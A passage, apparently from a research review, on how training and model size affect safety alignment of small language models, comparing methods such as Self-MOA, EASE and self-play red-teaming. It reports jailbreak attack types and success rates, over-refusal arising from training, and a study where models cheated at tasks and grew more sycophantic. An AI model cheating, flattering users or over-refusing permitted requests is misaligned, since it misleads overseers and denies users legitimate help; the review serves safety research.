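| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The model has the same knowledge in both columns, so the difference must come from how it uses that knowledge. The increase was larger in the two smaller models, and at 8 billion parameters it was small enough to be due to chance.

Latif and colleagues also tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. They added a safety instruction to the prompt during training and removed it for testing, much as in refusal steering. At each step they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had Claude Opus score the copies' answers, and moved the parameters towards the copies that scored best. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%,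 and mathematical accuracy barely changed.

So training brought the model back to its earlier level of safety but not clearly beyond it, as one would expect if it were recovering old behaviour. The training used only 30 different prompts, 15 of them harmful, but the copies wrote 90,000 answers to them, so the number of prompts alone understates how much computation this kind of training takes. The result comes from a single training run, and Claude Opus judged the answers in both training and testing.

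Evidence from inside the models suggests that instruction and safety training do more than activate an existing refusal mechanism. Researchers can find a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that, when strengthened, makes a model more likely to refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that pretrained models refuse some harmful requests and already have such a direction. But this training changes the direction, and the pretrained model's version works poorly in the finished chat model. Earlier research found that the chat model's direction does work in the pretrained model, so the two mechanisms probably overlap without being the same.

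### Models with no safety training

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training and found that they almost never refused before instruction tuning but did so reliably afterward. *SafeSteer* (2026) needs only 100 training samples, but it excludes purely pretrained models because it builds its training signal from refusals the model can already produce.

A chat model has not necessarily had safety training. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the official chat version of Mistral 7B (version 0.3) complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Developers seldom publish their safety data, so outsiders often can't tell whether such a model had weak safety training or none.

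Instruction training before self-alignment seems to matter more than safety training. The models in Constitutional AI and in Dineen and colleagues' experiment became safer even though they initially obeyed harmful requests, and Vicuna 7B also improved. All of them could follow an instruction to write a safer answer, which a model with only pretraining may not do. The pretrained Llama-3.2-3B barely improved, but that experiment was too small to be conclusive.

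None of these chat models is a perfect example of a model without safety training. The shared conversations used to train Vicuna probably included some refusals, as general instruction data often does. The models that Chacón Menke and Tan used aren't equivalent to a model without safety training either, because they had lost their tendency to refuse but kept much of what they had learned about harm.

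Earlier training may also explain some results better than size does. Phi-3, which had safety training, gave fairer answers than a much larger Llama-2 model. The Llama 3-8B model whose collapse Zhang attributed to its size had received only brief instruction tuning.

### Same size, different training

OLMo 3 makes it possible to follow safety through training, because its developers released the model at many stages. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions, all with 7 billion parameters. The "Instruct" and "Think" versions start from the same pretrained model, but the Think versions learn to reason at length. These are the shares of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on two tests:

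| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

In the Instruct branch, fine-tuning alone cut the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench by 36 percentage points, a reduction of over 90%. The rate differed by less, 29 points, between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. This comparison between fine-tuning and model size is rough, because the prompts may have differed and the Qwen3 models differ in training as well as size.

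Later training stages did not keep making the models safer. DPO made both the Instruct and Think branches less safe. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave twice as many unsafe answers as the version after fine-tuning. The Think versions were less safe than the Instruct versions at the same stage, but the two branches used different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

Five other versions went through reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, each with a different goal. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction-following, through 35.1% after mathematics, to 55.7% after general training. So at a fixed model size, reinforcement learning can make a model much safer or more harmful than it was, depending on what the training rewards. The low rate after instruction-following training is hard to interpret, because an answer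 can be harmless without being a refusal.

Over-refusal also depends more on training than on size. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refused sensitive questions about a country's culture than harmless ones. Across 17 models, the correlation between this gap and model size was only 0.17 and could easily have been due to chance. But in the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families, the gap grew at every stage, from fine-tuning to DPO to reinforcement learning. Together with Latif and colleagues' results, this suggests that the later stages can make a model more cautious about sensitive subjects without making it less harmful.

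The most direct test of how training history affects the gain would be to apply a self-alignment method to each version of OLMo 3, which would need no new pretraining. Latif and colleagues did not run this test.

### Differences that safety tests miss

Two models can also refuse equally often and still react differently to further training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared an ordinary pretrained model with one whose pretraining had included safety measures. Before any instruction tuning, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the ordinary model and 11% on the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning on data that included some refusals, both rates were near zero. The paper calls this equality misleading.

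Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the idea in a controlled experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They made six copies of one partly pretrained version and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen, from a different source such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. They then fine-tuned all six on the same data, which included examples of refusals.

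After fine-tuning, the copies differed by only about one point in refusals, general ability and instruction-following. The researchers then ran the same DPO training on each, using preferences about helpfulness. All the models refused less afterwards, but the loss depended on the last text they had seen in pretraining. The table gives the fall in refusals of harmful requests, in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

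| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The protective text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers, much like what a model writes during Constitutional AI. General writing about how AI should behave had no consistent effect, even though it contained more explicit refusals.

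The order of training also mattered. A model given both safety text and web text kept more of its refusals if the safety text came last. DPO then lowered its refusal rate on AdvBench by 2.6 points, compared with 12.7 when the safety text came first. The pattern also appeared in a second model family, and when reinforcement learning on arithmetic replaced DPO. The arithmetic training lowered the refusal rate by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 in the safety-text model, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

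The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points of general ability. A separate classifier measured little or no difference in how harmful the two models' answers were, so the extra refusals did not clearly make the model safer. The effect faded as safety text became a smaller share of pretraining. In a model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, the same 500 million tokens of safety text made almost no difference. A small model with that much pretraining would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the original 1% share.

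Lu and colleagues used ordinary preference data, not a model's own judgements, but many self-alignment methods also end with DPO. A developer who compares two starting models only by how often they refuse could therefore miss a difference in how DPO will affect them.

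## Can models of one or two billion parameters be aligned if a larger model does the judging?

Small models are often better at writing safe answers than at recognising them, so a developer may prefer to have a larger model do the judging. GPT-4o was the judge for Llama 3-8B, and ThinkSafe used a guard model to filter answers from models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) had larger models score every training answer. Their method, Self-MOA, made four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters clearly safer, but all four were unusually unsafe to begin with.

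### Self-MOA, step by step

The researchers took chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-3 1B, Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B and first removed their earlier safety training. Each model then went through 15 rounds of the following loop:

1. Two helper models rewrite 1,000 harmful prompts, one producing new variations and the other disguising their intent.
2. The small model answers each disguised prompt several times.
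3. Llama-Guard-3-8B scores every answer for safety, and UltraLM-13B scores it for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew an answer both harmful and useful become training data for the helpers, so later prompts target the model's current weaknesses.
5. The method sorts the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps a pair if the two answers differ enough in helpfulness or safety.

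Whenever about 1,000 pairs had accumulated, the small model trained on them. This happened eight times for Gemma-2, seven times for Gemma-3 and Llama, and five times for Qwen.

The training objective is a version of DPO with two goals, safety (weighted 0.99) and helpfulness (weighted 0.01). The more helpful answer in each pair always counts as preferred, and the safety scores adjust how far the model has to move towards it. The required shift is larger if that answer is also the safer one and smaller if it is the more harmful one.

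The original version of this objective divides the loss's safety adjustment by the helpfulness weight. Dividing by 0.01 makes the adjustment 100 times larger, so a pair whose preferred answer is harmful has almost no effect on the model. Saha and colleagues removed the division because it caused very large updates. Without it, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and safety scores run from 0 to 1, a pair whose preferred answer is completely harmful still changes the model about 90% as much at the start of training as one whose preferred answer is completely safe. The formula therefore favours safety much less than the weights suggest. The models may have become safer partly because the 13-billion-parameter judge often rated the safer answer as more helpful too.

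### What the small models gained

Saha and colleagues measured the results with two other automatic evaluators, which avoids grading the models with the judges that trained them. They compared Self-MOA with the reset models and with versions trained on about 70,000 human-supervised examples, six to eleven times as much data. SALAD-Bench is a collection of more than 21,000 harmful questions, with some additional disguised versions:

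| Change with Self-MOA | Compared with the reset models | Compared with human-supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, attack prompts | 41.2% better | 17.1% better |
| Safety, SALAD-Bench | 35.0% better | 12.3% better |
| Helpfulness, attack prompts | 9.4% worse | 6.75% worse |
| Helpfulness, SALAD-Bench | 0.3% better | 7.5% better |
| Helpfulness, harmless prompts | 4.1% worse | 0.7% better |

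The safety figures are relative changes in an average harmfulness score, so they aren't comparable with reductions in attack success rate. Some loss of helpfulness on attack prompts is desirable, because an automatic evaluator can rate compliance with a harmful request as helpful. The reset Gemma-2 and the version trained on human-supervised data both wrote an algorithm to deny people housing because of their religion when asked for one. After Self-MOA, Gemma-2 refused and suggested criteria such as income and rental history. The 4.1% loss of helpfulness on harmless prompts is a real drawback, though we can't tell from the score how much of it came from refusals.

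People also rated the answers. On average they scored Self-MOA's answers 7.94% higher for safety than those of the models trained on human-supervised data, and 2.67% higher for helpfulness. The average hides a large difference between models, however. A score of 5 means completely safe:

| Model | Reset | Human-supervised training | Self-MOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.20 |
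| Gemma-3 1B | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2.77 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

Self-MOA did worse than human-supervised training on two of the four models. Without Gemma-2, on which the human-supervised data had almost no effect, the averages are 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for human supervision. The ratings cover only 30 prompts per model, with one rater per answer, so even the differences between methods on a single model are uncertain. The improvement over the reset models is more convincing because it appears in all four models, though none reached 4, the score for "mostly safe".

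### How the reset affects the result

Removing the safety training made the experiment cleaner but gave the models much more room to improve. Saha and colleagues did not report how safe the original chat models were, so it is unclear whether Self-MOA made the models safer than the originals or only restored part of the safety lost in the reset. They warn that results may differ for a model that starts with its safety training intact.

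*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* applied one training method to two versions of a larger model, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model and one whose refusals had been removed. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against the ordinary model fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, a drop of 46 points, or 68%. The rate against the altered model fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, a drop of 75 points, or 76%. The two models ended up almost equally safe, so resetting a model this way before training can exaggerate the absolute gain a good deal and the relative gain somewhat less.

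Saha and colleagues found that very small models can learn from their own answers when larger models score them. Because of limited computing resources, they tested no model above 2 billion parameters, so their experiment can't show whether a 7-billion-parameter model would gain more from the same procedure.

### Learning to reason from a larger teacher

A developer can also have the larger model write the answers. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to reason about disguised harmful requests. These chat models already refused most plain harmful requests but were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

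The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. It received 10,000 harmful requests, each with a written safety policy for that type of harm. For each one, it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Llama-Guard-3-8B then removed the harmful answers, and the small model trained on the rest without seeing the policies.

This training made the small models reason about every request, even harmless ones, which is slow on a phone or another device with limited computing power. Shi and colleagues therefore added a stage to teach the model to reason only when a request resembled a jailbreak it was likely to answer harmfully. They ran 10,000 jailbreak prompts through the original small model and selected 1,500 that it had answered harmfully, and the teacher wrote reasoning for those. They mixed these examples with 1,750 ordinary tasks and 1,000 plain harmful requests, both of which were paired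 with direct answers.

The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak:

| Model | Before | Trained on direct refusals | Trained to reason every time | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

EASE removed 84% of harmful answers from the smallest model and about 90% from the other two. It needed little extra computation when the models were used. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote an average of 29 tokens before training, 31 with EASE, and 317 when trained to reason every time. With EASE, the model reasoned on about four fifths of the WildJailbreak prompts but on none of the general test questions. No model's general knowledge score fell by more than about one percentage point.

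WildJailbreak is a favourable test for EASE, because the 1,500 difficult prompts came from the same collection's training set. On a different set of real jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly less safe with EASE (3.5%) than when it reasoned every time (2.2%). Llama Guard filtered the training answers and also graded the results. The general tests contained no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they could easily miss over-refusal.

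For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones, perhaps because a small student can't follow very complex reasoning. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher reasoned so poorly that it made the student less safe, even after Llama Guard had removed the harmful answers. If filtering can't make a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning safe to train on, it probably can't turn a 1.5-billion-parameter model's own reasoning into good training data either. Qwen3-0.6B's own reasoning likewise added nothing to its refusals in the ThinkSafe experiments.

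### Small models that attack themselves

In safety self-play, a model learns to resist attacks that it writes itself. *Chasing Moving Targets* introduces one such method, Self-RedTeam. A single model acts first as the attacker, rewriting a harmful or harmless prompt to cause a mistake, and then as the defender, answering the rewritten prompt. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt and the answer are harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns reward when the defender fails, including by refusing a harmless prompt.

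In theory, the method guarantees that no prompt will draw a harmful answer once neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If such a prompt still existed, the attacker could exploit it, and the defender would do better to refuse. But the proof defines harm by the judge's score, so harmful answers that the judge wrongly scores as safe can remain. Real training is also not guaranteed to reach this point.

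Self-RedTeam used the same judge to train models of different sizes. The average relative improvement on tests of harmful requests was 33.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, 39.5% at 7 billion parameters and 44.7% at 14 billion. Better judging can't explain this trend. The larger models may have learned more from the same verdicts, or they may have trained against better attacks, since each model wrote its own. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) supports the second explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one of its own size.

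The advantage of size is less clear against attackers that adapt to the model's answers. The table gives attack success rates before and after Self-RedTeam. AutoDAN searches automatically for wording that works, and X-Teaming uses GPT-4o to plan an attack over several turns:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | 86.6% → 53.9% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 74.2% → 37.2% |
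| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

The 3-billion-parameter model improved least against AutoDAN but most against X-Teaming, and its relative gain against PAIR matched that of the 14-billion-parameter model. It remained far from safe, since more than half of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked. It answered 89.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 87.2%, so it did not become more cautious there. Other judge models graded the adaptive attacks, so the gains don't come only from learning to satisfy WildGuard.

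EASE looks much stronger against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 36–42% before training to at most 2% afterwards. However, Shi and colleagues used different harmful requests and a different grader, and their percentages are consistent with only 50 prompts per attack. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that a small model gains more robustness from a teacher's reasoning than from its own attacks.

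Having one model play both sides may also limit the method. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that shared parameters can mix up the two goals, for example by making the attacker refuse to write attacks, and trains two separate models instead. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, also separated the roles and trained the judge too, starting from Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their defender lost a point for a harmful answer, got nothing for a plain refusal and earned a point for a safe answer that offered useful guidance. Attack success fell at all three sizes, and the largest model was the safest after training. The 4-billion-parameter model kept most of its reasoning ability, with accuracy on a mathematics competition falling from 67.4% to 65.2%.

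The judge in TriPlay-RL also became more accurate at every size, which is further evidence that a small model can learn to judge harm. But it learned from labels that several outside models had voted on. Even *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a single model to write both the attacks and the answers, relied on an outside language model to score each answer from 1 to 5. The method sharply reduced attack success in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In all these methods, "self-play" refers to how the text is generated, and the reward still comes from elsewhere.

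### Confidence instead of a judge

Shen and colleagues trained models without an outside judge by rewarding them for confident answers. After training, their two 3-billion-parameter chat models resisted almost all of a standard set of jailbreaks, but those attacks had been written in advance using another model.

The success of attacks adapted to the trained models depended more on model family than on size. Neither GCG, which searches for harmful character strings, nor RandomSearch, a different search method, ever succeeded against the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Against the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion, GCG succeeded 3% to 6% of the time and RandomSearch 11% to 29%. A model with low scores on fixed jailbreaks can therefore still have a weakness that an attacker with access to the model could find.

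Confidence is an imperfect guide to whether any single answer is safe. If the confidence scores followed a bell curve, a random safe answer would score higher than a random harmful one about 66% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B, 76% for Llama-3.1-8B, 75% for Qwen2.5-3B and 72% for Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller model's scores are therefore a weaker signal of safety in the Llama family but a slightly stronger one in the Qwen family.

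The signal evidently does matter. Reversing it to reward uncertainty raised Qwen2.5-3B's attack success rate from 15.3% to 23.7%, while random rewards left the rate almost unchanged.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of reward to work. The model must already give good answers with reasonable probability, and it must tend to be more confident when it is right. Shen and colleagues' chat models met both conditions because of their earlier safety training, but the reset models in Self-MOA might not, and an outside judge is most useful in that case.

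Too much training on confidence also causes over-refusal, because a stock refusal is an easy way to be confident. Shen and colleagues stopped after 30 steps, beyond which training added little safety and raised the risk of refusing harmless requests. The trained model's refusals can be blunt. In one example, a prompt asked the trained Llama-3.2-3B for a paragraph of fiction in which a doctor recommends heroin for depression. The model refused in one sentence and offered other help, but didn't mention where a depressed person could find support.

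### Is it still self-alignment?

The methods differ in which parts of the work they leave to the small model:

| Method | Model trained | Who writes the training answers | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-MOA | 1–2 billion | The model itself | Models with 8 and 13 billion parameters |
| EASE | 1.5–3 billion | A 14-billion-parameter teacher | An 8-billion-parameter guard |
| Self-RedTeam | 3–14 billion | The model itself | A 7-billion-parameter guard |
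| TriPlay-RL | 4–14 billion | The model itself | A model trained on outside models' votes |
| Training on confidence | 3–8 billion | The model itself | The model's own confidence |

EASE is distillation, since it uses the small model only to find which jailbreaks that model fails on. Training on confidence is the closest of the five methods to pure self-alignment, although it depends on safety training already done by someone else.

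Self-MOA lies in between. Its judges have 4 to 13 times as many parameters as the models they train, but they supply only a ranking and some scores, never a better answer. The small model could already write every answer in its training data, so Self-MOA's success shows that models of 1 to 2 billion parameters can produce safer answers and learn from them, even after losing their safety training. It provides no evidence that they can judge which answers are safer. To test that, a researcher could repeat Self-MOA with each small model's own judgments in place of the two outside scores.

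The judge's size is a poor measure of how much outside help a method uses. Guards with under a billion parameters beat Llama Guard 3 in Lenin and colleagues' comparison, so a developer could probably replace Self-MOA's safety judge with one smaller than the model being trained. The method would still rely on outside supervision, because those small guards learned from large sets of labelled answers. A stronger judge may also help less than expected. Replacing WildGuard with the newer Qwen3Guard in Self-RedTeam improved Qwen2.5-7B's results by an average of only 4%.

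Training on an outside judge's choices also passes the judge's preferences on to the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose which of a model's own answers to train it on. Models that had learned to cheat at their tasks cheated less in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, consistently got worse. The pattern was broadly the same when models chose answers by their own confidence or judgement. A developer who uses a larger model as the judge therefore still has to test the trained model for faults that the judge doesn't penalise.
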